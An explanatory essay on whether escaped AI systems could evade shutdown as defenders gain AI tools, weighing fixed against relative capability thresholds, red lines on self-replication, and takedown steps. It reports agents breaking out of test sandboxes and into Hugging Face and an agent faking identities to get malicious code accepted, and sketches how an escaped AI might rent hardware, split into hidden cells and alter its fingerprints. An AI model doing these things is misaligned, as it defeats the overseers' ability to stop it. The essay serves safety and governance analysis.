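# Whether an AI Could Evade Shutdown When Its Pursuers Also Have AI

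## Escaped AI systems, the people who would stop them, and two kinds of threshold

An AI system evades shutdown if it keeps at least some copies of itself running while people try to find and disable them. This depends on autonomous replication, the more basic ability to obtain computers and run working copies of itself on them without human help. Developers and government institutes test AI models for this ability. The UK AI Security Institute treats self-replication as a precursor to evading human control, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

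A replication test mostly measures the AI's own abilities. Whether an escaped system would keep running also depends on the defenders who would detect, locate or disable it: hosting providers (companies that rent out computers), security teams, police, governments and the developer. Defenders are acquiring AI tools too, and researchers disagree about how this should affect the threshold for considering an AI dangerous. Some would set the threshold at a fixed level of AI capability, while others would move it as defenders get better or worse. A third group would keep a fixed test but treat a positive result only as a warning.

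### Weights, agents and running copies

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto powerful chips and starts software that feeds text in and reads text out. That working set-up is a running copy. Anyone with the file and enough chips can start a thousand running copies.

An agent is a model with tools. It picks a tool (a web search, say, or a command typed to a computer), reads the result and decides what to do next, as the beginner's guide *AI escaped its sandbox* explains. An agent often acts on one computer while its model runs on another. It can delete files on a laptop in Leeds while its weights sit in a datacenter in Texas, and it stops when the datacenter stops responding. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Can we just pull the plug?* points out that ordinary users don't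 turn off the model when they turn off their laptop or phone. Even the datacenter has no single plug, since strong AI systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. But the developer controls those computers and can shut them down one after another.

A developer can no longer shut down every copy of a model by itself once one runs on hardware it does not control. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* separates a rogue internal deployment, where the model runs inside the developer's own datacenter, from a rogue external one, where the weights leave the datacenter and run elsewhere. A developer that discovers an internal deployment can cut the power. To stop an external one, it has to ask strangers for help, some of them abroad, and it may not know whom to ask. In Gulf News' *Experts warn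 rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, says that in the external case either the AI pays for its own computers or the people paying do not know it is there, and "they can't unplug you".

Sources disagree about how many such computers exist. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replies in the same article that the scenario is unrealistic, because the best current models need massive datacenters and few places in the world could host them. However, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster of machines that nobody monitors. The disagreement may be partly about scale. A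 company needs enormous datacenters to serve millions of customers at once, but a single running copy needs far less hardware. So Thickstun's point applies more to how large an escaped population could grow than to whether one copy could find a computer to run on.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it on the day of release, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies. The question of whether the model could escape the developer's control therefore does not arise.

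### Breakout, break-in and full escape

News reports in 2026 used "escape" and "going rogue" for events that have little in common from a defender's point of view.

A breakout happens when an agent gets past the limits of its test environment by any route the designers did not intend. That environment is usually a sandbox, a virtual computer that isolates the agent from the real one and often from the internet. A break-in is unauthorized access to somebody else's system, which human criminals achieve every day. A full escape happens when working copies of the agent run on outside hardware and no longer need the developer's machines.

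An AI can break into other systems without first breaking out of its test environment, and it can also break out without breaking in. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had entered real systems during tests. All three traced the incidents to misconfigured test environments that were connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

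Even the July agents did not fully escape. They earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power, ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* observes, and OpenAI began shutting the runs down once its own monitoring flagged them. ITWeb uses a demanding standard, a "self-sovereign" agent that earns money, holds it, buys computers and replicates. An AI could evade shutdown without meeting all of that standard, since a copy on stolen hardware needs no income, but a copy would have to survive the developer's decision to stop it. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and a further type he calls insider infiltration are still hypothetical.

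Some researchers object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra of Columbia University told reporters that the July agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, inside a sandbox with very lax security. He may well be right about blame and motive, but a copy that keeps running because of a badly written instruction is as hard to remove as one with aims of its own.

"Loss of control" is a looser term, and its definitions differ. A United Nations scientific panel uses it for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack plausibly meets the panel's definition for the days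 it lasted, but it hardly meets the narrower one.

### What shutdown evasion requires

An escaped system would have to keep hardware to run on, avoid notice for long enough, and replace the copies that defenders remove. *The Closing Window* gives a similar list of necessary abilities: acquiring computing resources, copying weights to new servers, and adapting to challenges such as shutdown attempts.

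These requirements conflict. More copies need more machines, and every rental or intrusion gives defenders one more thing to notice. A system that stays very small is hard to find but easy to wipe out if someone finds it. This tradeoff also depends on the system's skill. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, suggests that early attempts may leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer and to pace its activity.

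An AI could also avoid notice without hiding, if it looked to its hosting provider like a small company that pays on time. One reply to the forum question *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* argues that an AI could earn money legitimately, through freelance work or a software business, and would then be much harder to detect than one that steals.

### The steps of a takedown

A takedown is a coordinated effort to cut off an unwanted system from the computers, accounts and money it runs on. Gruetzemacher divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, much like the standard cycle security teams use for ordinary hacking. When copies are running on strangers' machines, the work involves more steps. Someone has to notice something unusual, recognize it as an AI, locate it, get authority to act, disable it and prevent its return.

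The first people to notice an escaped AI will probably not be looking for one. A hosting provider might see a customer's payments bounce, or a hospital's security team might see a server sending data at three in the morning. AI tools could help a great deal, because the work is mostly reading activity records that no human has time to read. So far, detection has been slow even when developers and testers were running the models themselves. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that detection took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, across the test incidents public at the time. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

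Recognizing that the intruder is an AI is a separate problem, because from outside its activity can look much like a criminal gang's. The research institute RAND ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists proper attribution of the attack as a key need that emerged. Security firms and intelligence agencies would do most of this work, together with the developer, which knows how its model tends to behave. AI tools can help sort the evidence. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to rebuild the timeline and separate genuine activity from decoys, according to the security company Conscia.

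Locating the system means finding the physical machines it runs on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this first among its emergency measures, and describes a scenario in which the AI has reached only a few easily located datacenters as optimistic. Hosting providers and network operators hold the relevant records, which police can compel them to hand over. An AI tool could quickly compare records from many companies if the companies agree to share them.

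Then someone has to have the authority to act. A hosting provider can usually close an account that breaks its terms, but for machines in several countries and under several owners, there may be nobody in charge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives as its main concern about replication that once copies have spread across organizations, no party can enforce shutdown over all of them. Someone in the forum thread asked which government agency has this job, and nobody there could name one. In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill would also make developers keep the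 technical means to shut their systems down, which helps with copies on their own hardware but much less with copies elsewhere. AI tools help least at this step, because even if they draft a request to a judge, the judge still has to read it.

The people who run the machines would disable the copies, while banks and payment companies would freeze the AI's money. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* notes that disabling the copies is relatively straightforward technically if the AI is confined to datacenters. Timing is harder, because copies that survive the first hour can replace those that were disabled. Software that acts on many machines at once would help.

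To keep the system from returning, defenders close the security holes it used and make new hardware harder to get. The same paper proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms. AI tools could find and fix the holes faster than people do, but someone still has to install the fixes, which can take years at schools, hospitals and water systems.

The removal time is the average time from when a copy starts running to when defenders disable it. It is the sum of the times taken by each step from noticing the copy to disabling it, so the slowest step largely determines the total. If AI tools cut detection from ten days to an hour but a court order still takes three weeks, the removal time falls by only about a third, from 31 days to 21.

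### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is a capability level that counts as dangerous regardless of what defenders can do. A relative threshold is a level that counts as dangerous only against defenders of a stated strength at a stated time.

A population of AI copies grows when its reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, is above 1. In an invented example, a developer tests a model with no defender present and finds that each running copy sets up one new working copy every five days. If defenders take twenty days to remove a copy, the reproduction number is 4 and the population grows. If they take only two days, it is 0.4 and the population shrinks.

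The model gets the same test score in both worlds, so it meets a fixed threshold of "can set up working copies unaided" in both. It meets a relative threshold only where defenders are slow, and that result can change next year even if the model doesn't. The result could change in either direction, since removal time also depends on how well the AI hides, which a test without a defender may not measure at all.

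Gruetzemacher's work gives the relative view some support. He argues that better security engineering can make regaining control extremely costly where it would otherwise be impossible. If so, the outcome depends on the defenses as well as on the AI. He argues from design principles, though, and does not measure how far any particular defense would shift the result.

### Containment and eradication

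People who disagree about thresholds often have different goals for the takedown in mind. Some are thinking of containment, which keeps the number of copies small, and others of eradication, which removes every copy.

Gruetzemacher treats containment and elimination as successive stages. Containment requires only that the AI cannot operate freely, even if it survives. Defenders then have to eliminate it before they relax their measures, or the threat will return. He expects elimination to be harder than containment if the AI works against its pursuers, since it might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart them later.

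Copies of the AI could survive even in the fast-defender world above, where the running population shrinks toward zero. The arithmetic covers only running copies that defenders can find at the usual speed. It leaves out a copy on an unusually well-hidden machine and a weights file on an unplugged hard drive, which sends no traffic for a search to detect. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that if weights reach even a limited group, authorities might stop the spread but would find it extremely difficult to verify that no further copies exist.

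The claim that defenders would hold an escaped AI to a few hundred machines is therefore compatible with the claim that nobody would ever get rid of it. Whether containment is good enough depends on what the remaining copies can do. *The Closing Window* allows that some replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. A small leftover population of such systems would be a nuisance that defenders could live with, as they do with old computer viruses. Even a handful of copies would be more than a nuisance if the system could help design a weapon.

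## The case for a fixed capability threshold

Supporters of a fixed threshold would restrict a model once it can copy itself and keep running unaided, and would keep the restriction even if defenders improved. Some believe even excellent defenders could not undo an escape. Others doubt that anyone can measure the world's defenses well enough to rely on them.

### One surviving copy

Segerie (2024) argues in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an AI able to replicate and adapt could not be brought back under control once it escaped. Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), defines adaptation as the system changing itself and its behavior to avoid detection and shutdown.

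Segerie describes replication as a series of ordinary purchases. The system opens an account with a cloud company, pays for a virtual machine, installs its weights there and starts the new copy. Money is one of the main constraints. If a chip costs a dollar an hour to rent, a copy that reliably earns more than that for each chip it uses can cover its costs and save toward another copy. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but he compares the copies that would remain to an endemic virus.

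Segerie thinks the system would come back even if defenders then rebooted every server at the largest cloud companies. Its weights would already be on file-sharing networks, where anyone could download them and restart the system, and other copies might lie dormant on private computers. Shutting down the internet would stop the spread for a while, but the world's deliveries also depend on it, so cities would gradually starve. The system needs to survive in only one place to spread again. On this view, stronger defenders can change how disruptive each cleanup is, but they can't stop the system from eventually returning.

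This is a good argument that eradication would fail, but it does not show that containment would fail too. A copy that somebody restarts from an old hard drive faces the same defenders as the copies before it. If the defenders remove copies faster than the copies can replace themselves, the new outbreak dies out too. Defenders would have to keep this up indefinitely, and a lapse of a few months might let the system spread widely.

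Segerie answers that the survivors would change. Copies that hide well last longer, so the population should get better at hiding and at gathering resources. He cites a simulation of evolution in which playing dead helped organisms avoid elimination. He also gives the example of file fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents that defenders can use to search for known files. A system that retrained itself slightly would have a different code, so the search would miss it. He estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI with full powers of adaptation would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

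That figure is a personal estimate, and the argument behind it has a gap. Selection requires differences that copies pass on, and exact copies of a weights file don't differ. For selection to occur, the system would have to retrain itself, or at least keep changing the notes and software it runs with. Substantial retraining takes much more hardware than running a copy, so a population that defenders keep small may not have enough.

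Segerie thinks early versions without full adaptation would probably be "very dumb", and that people could stop them if they caused too much disruption, although he is unsure how competently society would respond. He does not expect the first systems of this kind to kill everyone, and worries more about the generation after them. His argument therefore supports a fixed threshold at the point where a model can hide and adapt much more than one at the point where it can simply copy itself.

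### Human-level AI and a concerted effort to stop it

The persistence argument would have little urgency if only a superhuman AI could survive a serious search. In the discussion below Segerie's post, Hjalmar Wijk argued that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely in a world like the present one, even with a concerted global effort. Wijk is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

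He assumes that the AIs already have money, which leaves three problems: getting chips, installing and maintaining them, and avoiding the people trying to find the AIs.

Wijk thinks defenders would find it extremely hard to keep the AIs from getting any chips. There are huge numbers of untracked chips around the world, including the graphics cards in gaming computers, and he says he could rent or buy them from many sellers with minimal identity checks. An AI could pay people to buy cards in shops, receive online orders through intermediaries, or have someone set up a fake startup. The United States and its allies could confiscate gaming cards or buy them up, but other countries might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent that dislikes the restrictions.

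He expects the AIs to find operators in many parts of the world who will house the machines and ask few questions. If governments prevented this, an AI could put machines in ordinary office buildings, since a single installation doesn't need much power.

Wijk also roughly calculated how much hardware one installation would need. He imagined a very large model of about ten terabytes, split across 20 servers with eight high-end chips each. The servers pass partial results to one another over a connection of one gigabyte a second. Each token (a word or piece of a word) requires about 32 kilobytes of partial results, so the connection can carry at most 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to be realistic, and estimated that the chips would then work at about 20 to 25 percent capacity. If each agent uses 50 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens a second would serve about 300 agents. Wijk called the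 set-up borderline and warned that he had reconstructed the numbers hastily. But if they are even roughly right, an escaped AI could run a very large model with 160 chips and an ordinary connection, far less hardware than the massive datacenters Thickstun thinks it would need.

To avoid capture, the AIs could divide into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each working out its own security so that a mistake in one would not expose the others. Wijk notes that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate completely, even when governments spent heavily on trying. AI cells may be easier to eliminate, though, because copies of one model tend to make similar choices, including similar mistakes, while members of a hacker network differ in their habits. Investigators who worked out how one cell rented its servers might find many others the same way.

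Wijk thinks the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply of GPUs (the chips that run AI models), and that the AIs' position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. He does not claim that they would get 5 percent or more of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. Nor does he claim that these skills alone would let an AI take over or do significant damage. That would probably require much greater abilities, many more resources, or AIs already working in places such as the military. He also declines to defend the idea that fairly unintelligent agents could cause a massive disaster by replicating.

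So Wijk grants that defenders could contain the AIs and doubts only that they could remove all of them. His claim is also relative to particular defenders, a world like that of 2024 making a concerted effort. It supports a fixed threshold only if defenders will never do much better than that. Wijk doesn't estimate how much AI tools would help the people searching. If the tools help a great deal, his claim could fail without any change in the escaped AI.

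### What a clearly incapable model shows

Because evading shutdown requires the difficult skills on this list, Wijk concluded that developers could test for them to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He wrote that if a model clearly could not do the security work needed to avoid being shut down, this would be fairly strong evidence that it could not pose a threat.

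A fixed capability threshold would spare a developer from having to predict how quickly police forces will adopt AI or how many hosting providers will check identities. The developer would only have to show that the model lacks an ability every successful escape requires. If the model fails the test, that result can therefore be reassuring. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a model that passes might evade every defender or might get caught on the first day.

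Another participant pointed out that a developer might give a model broad access to the developer's own systems, where it could do serious harm without escaping. Wijk agreed that his claim had been too broad. The inability argument covers rogue agents operating independently, but not sabotage from within the company.

A tester also has to be sure that the model failed because it lacked the ability. BGR describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models software tools and instructions for operating a computer. With these, the models explored their surroundings, planned how to copy themselves and worked around obstacles until they succeeded. They could not have done so without the tools. A developer that tested the same models with poor tools would have reported that they could not copy themselves, even though anyone with better tools could have enabled them to do it.

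Wijk's later work shows that even a careful claim that an AI cannot do something usually contains an assumption about defenders. He and Ajeya Cotra led a study of AI agents inside the companies that build them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. The researchers asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment inside these companies without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

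METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains what "robust" means here. The agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both results depend on the company's response, so the same agents might well keep going at a company that never investigated or that treated the problem as a low priority. The company in the study also had the unusual advantage of owning the machines, so the finding does not carry over directly to copies on strangers' hardware.

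METR expects rogue deployments to become more robust within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", a condition that Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes. METR thus expects the answer to depend on the companies' defenses as well as on the models. Participation in the study was voluntary, and companies could withdraw without public notice and redact their own information. METR says the redactions did not affect its main conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

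An inability claim therefore assumes that defenders will not become weaker than the ones the tester had in mind. This assumes less than a forecast that defenders will keep pace with better AI, but it can still fail, for instance if a government cuts its cybercrime unit or a large hosting provider stops reviewing suspicious accounts. Only a claim of very basic inability avoids the assumption. For example, a model that cannot start a working copy of itself on a computer somebody gives it will not evade shutdown even if no defenders are looking for it. Developers will find it harder to claim this kind of inability as models improve, and the copying experiment suggests that they already cannot claim it for some models.

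### A release that nobody can reverse

Before release, a developer can test its model repeatedly and with different tools. It has no comparable way to test the world's defenses, which consist of thousands of hosting providers, banks and police forces that do not answer to it and may not know how well they would perform. A threshold that depends only on the model lets the developer base its decision on information it can get.

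The argument is especially strong for open-weight models. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can use a relative threshold and withdraw the model if defenses turn out weaker than it thought or get worse, provided nobody has stolen the weights. A company that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them. To apply a relative threshold honestly, it would have to estimate how defenders will perform for as long as people keep copies, including in the countries where defenders are weakest.

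The model may also improve during that time. Users can train published weights further and connect them to better tools, so a model that fails a replication test on the day of release might pass a year later. A cautious developer would need to set its threshold below the dangerous level to allow for this. Segerie considers open-weight development a severe threat for similar reasons, and complains that testing at the large companies does nothing about it.

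However, capability is harder to measure than this argument suggests. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute has noted that artificial test environments make a model's abilities difficult to judge. The institute gave models internet access for this reason, and one agent then invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. A developer can safely measure whether a model can copy files and start programs. It is much harder to measure in a laboratory whether the model can stay hidden from people looking for it, because the laboratory has to supply those people. The developer's advantage is therefore largest for replication and smallest for evasion.

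A published model can't be recalled, which also weakens a fixed threshold once one developer publishes a model above it. Withholding similar models then adds little safety, and the world has to depend on its defenders anyway. A fixed threshold works best when every capable developer observes it, so Segerie called for a nonproliferation treaty and later helped organize an international campaign.

### Proposed red lines on self-replication

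In this debate, a red line is a prohibition that applies in all circumstances. Scientists from China and the West proposed one on self-replication at a meeting in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* by the research organization FAR.AI.

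The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign that Segerie helped lead, began in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. It is run by CeSIA and The Future Society, has more than 300 prominent signatories, and asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. The organizers do not endorse this or any other specific line, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. At the launch, Segerie repeated the reason for acting early that he had given in 2024. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes him as wanting to prevent "large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen".

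These proposals restrict what a system is able to do. The World Economic Forum's (2025) example instead prohibits a behavior, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". A model that could replicate but reliably refused to would violate the Beijing rule but comply with the Forum's, so only the Beijing wording sets a fixed capability threshold. Under the Forum's wording, the main question is whether developers can trust the model's behavior, which a thief could change by retraining the stolen weights.

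Another example in the *Global Call*, the "termination principle," is closer to a relative threshold. It would prohibit developing any system that people could not immediately terminate if they lost meaningful control of it. Whether people can terminate a system depends on who is trying and where the copies are. A developer might comply while the model runs in its own datacenter but not after someone steals a copy, even though the model is the same.

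Self-replication has an advantage over other candidates for a red line because testers can recognize it. The OECD blog post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which presents its authors' own views, contrasts it with "power-seeking". An AI that asks for more computing power might be seeking power or just doing its job, whereas self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The post recommends defining what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

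The same post would require developers to demonstrate before deployment that their systems will not cross the line, much as a nuclear plant operator must demonstrate a very low chance of failure before starting the plant. Fines and criminal penalties might deter other harms, but they come too late if the harm is an irreversible loss of control. The post concedes that developers of today's language models probably could not do this. It holds that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, even if developers do not yet know how to reach it.

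By September 2026, advocates of red lines were putting more emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit it. The Future of Life Institute made a similar demand in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026), responding to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models. The emphasis on self-improvement fits the older proposals, since the Beijing rule already covered both copying and improvement. It also matters to the persistence argument, because defenders who can contain unchanging copies might not be able to contain copies that keep getting more capable. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) still suggests limits on replication for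 models nearing dangerous thresholds, alongside controlled access to computing power.

The main drawback of a red line on copying is that it may stop models that today's defenders could handle. The models in the experiment that BGR describes copied themselves with nobody trying to stop them, so they would already cross a strict line on copying. A model like that might leave obvious traces and have no way to pay for hosting. If defenders could find and remove its copies within hours, a ban would take away the model's legitimate uses for a small gain in safety. Supporters could raise the line from copying to shutdown evasion, which is much closer to the danger they have in mind. But then a tester would need people to play the pursuers, and the result would depend on how good those people were and what tools they had.

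## The case for judging escape against current defenders

Supporters of a relative threshold accept that the result of an evasion test depends on who plays the pursuers, because the danger outside the laboratory does too. An AI that could have kept running for years in 2024 might last only a week against hosting providers and police with better tools. A threshold based on 2024 defenses would then restrict the AI for little benefit.

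### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Segerie's 2024 post that he thought the opposite. He did not find autonomous replication a very compelling account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

He expects escaped AIs to operate at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people's attempts to detect them and shut them down. A company's model runs on machines that the company pays for, repairs and protects. An escaped model would have to find its own machines and keep finding new ones, and the computing power it used to hide and replace lost copies would be unavailable for other work.

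An escaped AI would also tend to fall behind, because AI companies keep building better models. If it stayed the same, it would soon face defenders with a more capable model. Ngo argues that to stay relevant it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with far less computing power. Wijk's rough design for a hidden installation had 160 chips, while a leading company trains its models on many thousands.

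The AI could try to catch up by growing, but once it spent large amounts of money, it would have to fool the police and anyone else who might notice. Ngo compares an operation that uses millions of dollars' worth of computing to a large criminal organization, which governments have many ways to detect and suppress. He thinks defenders would find it hard to stop the AIs from earning money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing.

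Ngo limits this argument to AIs of roughly human ability or slightly above. He grants that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people at almost everything, could overcome all these obstacles, and that their escape would be terrible. Among weaker AIs, he worries more about those that people deploy on purpose. There will be millions of these, some doing very sensitive work such as building better AI, and they could subvert important institutions from inside. He compares worrying about escaped AIs to worrying about North Korea's weapons program while the United States and China race to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea could cause trouble, but it would fall further behind, and a world with the political will to stop the race could deal with North Korea too.

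Ngo did not propose a relative threshold, but most of his argument is about what defenders do. If cloud companies rented chips to anyone and the police never investigated, an escaped AI could grow much larger before anyone interfered. His claim that escaped AIs would stay small and outclassed is compatible with Wijk's argument from the same discussion, which was only about removing the last copies.

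### Whether defenders keep their lead

Escaped AIs would fall behind AI companies only if the companies keep advancing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that governments might want to slow AI development if it began to look dangerous, which could let escaped AIs overtake the companies. He guessed that the presence of quite powerful escaped AIs would make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate such a slowdown could also restrict escaped AIs. Greenblatt thought this was likely, at maybe 60 percent, but not likely enough for comfort. He noted that AI companies need human employees, which makes them easier to track and shut down, while escaped AIs might need none. A slowdown could also hold back the defenders' own tools if they depend on the newest models.

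An escaped AI might not need to improve itself if it could steal better models. Another participant asked why an AI with good hacking skills couldn't just take the leading companies' progress. One successful theft of newer weights would erase much of the companies' lead, although the AI would still need enough hardware to run them. Ngo had already said he thought most people could manage tasks like buying computing power, whereas the more plausible dangers involve expert or superhuman hacking. Greenblatt objected that replication probably takes a decent software engineer, and Ngo agreed. So a model could pass a replication test and still be far from able to steal an AI company's weights, and Ngo's argument is strongest for such models.

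Ngo also assumes that defenders would try to stop escaped AIs. One participant in the discussion put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at around 60 percent. This person knew of no law anywhere against an autonomous AI existing if it otherwise obeys the law, and doubted that the public would care much about AIs that behaved like small companies. Segerie had a similar doubt, and Ngo answered that the response would depend on scale, since a large operation would give the authorities many reasons to act. Segerie conceded that his warnings about a point of no return had been "a bit too much", but still thought that escaped AIs might be very hard to stop.

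Defenders' strength therefore depends on their willingness to act as well as their tools. A small, law-abiding population of AIs might survive for years because nobody thought it worth searching for. Ngo could accept that, because he is concerned with whether the AIs could become powerful. Their survival would still count as shutdown evasion if the developer wanted the copies gone and could not persuade anyone to help.

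### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The risk from a model depends on both its capabilities and the setting in which it uses them. Research on AI regulation similarly distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is the amount of risk considered acceptable, for example a maximum probability of a given harm. A capability threshold is an ability at which a developer has to add safety measures. Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), call capability a key risk factor that is easier to evaluate than risk itself. They suggest that risk thresholds can help regulators and companies set capability thresholds.

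Under a relative threshold for escape, a government might tolerate a model only if its escaped copies would have a reproduction number of 0.5 or less, so that each generation of copies is at most half as large as the last. In the simple example used earlier, the reproduction number is the time defenders take to remove a copy divided by the time one copy needs to set up another. If removal takes twenty days, the model passes only if it needs at least forty days to set up a new copy. If removal takes two days, a model that needs only four days passes. With the same tolerance for risk, the government can therefore accept a model that copies itself ten times as fast when defenders are faster.

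Any mistake about the defenders makes a relative threshold wrong too. If the true removal time is forty days rather than twenty, a model that barely passed has a reproduction number of 1, and its population stops shrinking. A fixed threshold is attractive in practice because it avoids this problem. A government that wants a relative threshold needs a cautious estimate of removal time and has to redo it whenever conditions change, for instance if cheap home computers become able to run large models.

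Bernardi and colleagues examine how a society could raise the level of AI capability it can tolerate. Their *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts measures that limit AI capabilities with measures that help society live with them. They expect limits to become less feasible as smaller and smaller groups become able to train advanced systems. They add that limits are not failsafe and block beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

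They divide adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy, and use loss of control as one of three worked examples. Avoidance makes a dangerous use of an existing capability less likely. For an escaped AI, cloud companies might check customers' identities, so that a model able to rent a server finds no one willing to rent to it. Defense blocks or reduces the first harms once the dangerous use has begun, as when a hosting provider disables copies of the AI before they do damage. Remedy limits the total damage afterwards, for instance by restoring a hospital's records from backups.

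*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that society will need both capability limits and adaptation, which is more cautious than judging a model's ability to escape only against current defenders. A developer could follow this advice by restricting a model now and relaxing the restriction only after defenders had shown that they could handle the model.

### When both sides have advanced AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic when he spoke to TIME in January 2024. The interviewer asked what would happen if somebody who wanted to dominate others built that goal into an AI. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which would not exist if anyone could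 download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly.

LeCun's claim depends on the good AIs being smarter. He expects them to be, because he wants developers to share AI as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail. But an open release gives everyone the same model on the same day. Defenders would have to get their advantage from something else, such as more chips, more staff or better knowledge of their own networks. They may well have all of these against an AI running on stolen hardware, as Ngo argues. But LeCun does not explain who would run the good AIs or how they would find the bad ones.

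Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more detailed case for defense in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its bad ending, an AI that has gained control of most of the world releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones kill the few survivors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, reprinted Buterin's essay and replied to it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), and other researchers joined the discussion.

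Buterin objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029. People with that kind of technology would also have much better defenses than people have today, so he asks what would happen if both sides improved.

His example of a pandemic shows how several imperfect defenses can combine. He estimates that cleaner indoor air would reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Telling infected people immediately, so that they isolate, would reduce it by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles.

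The same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI. With the slow defenders in the earlier example, the reproduction number was 4. If identity checks doubled the time needed to set up a copy, and better monitoring halved the removal time, the number would fall to 1. Any further reduction would make the population shrink. But effects multiply like this only if the defenses fail independently. An AI that took over a respectable company's cloud account might get past the identity checks and also avoid detection by the monitoring software, because its activity would look normal.

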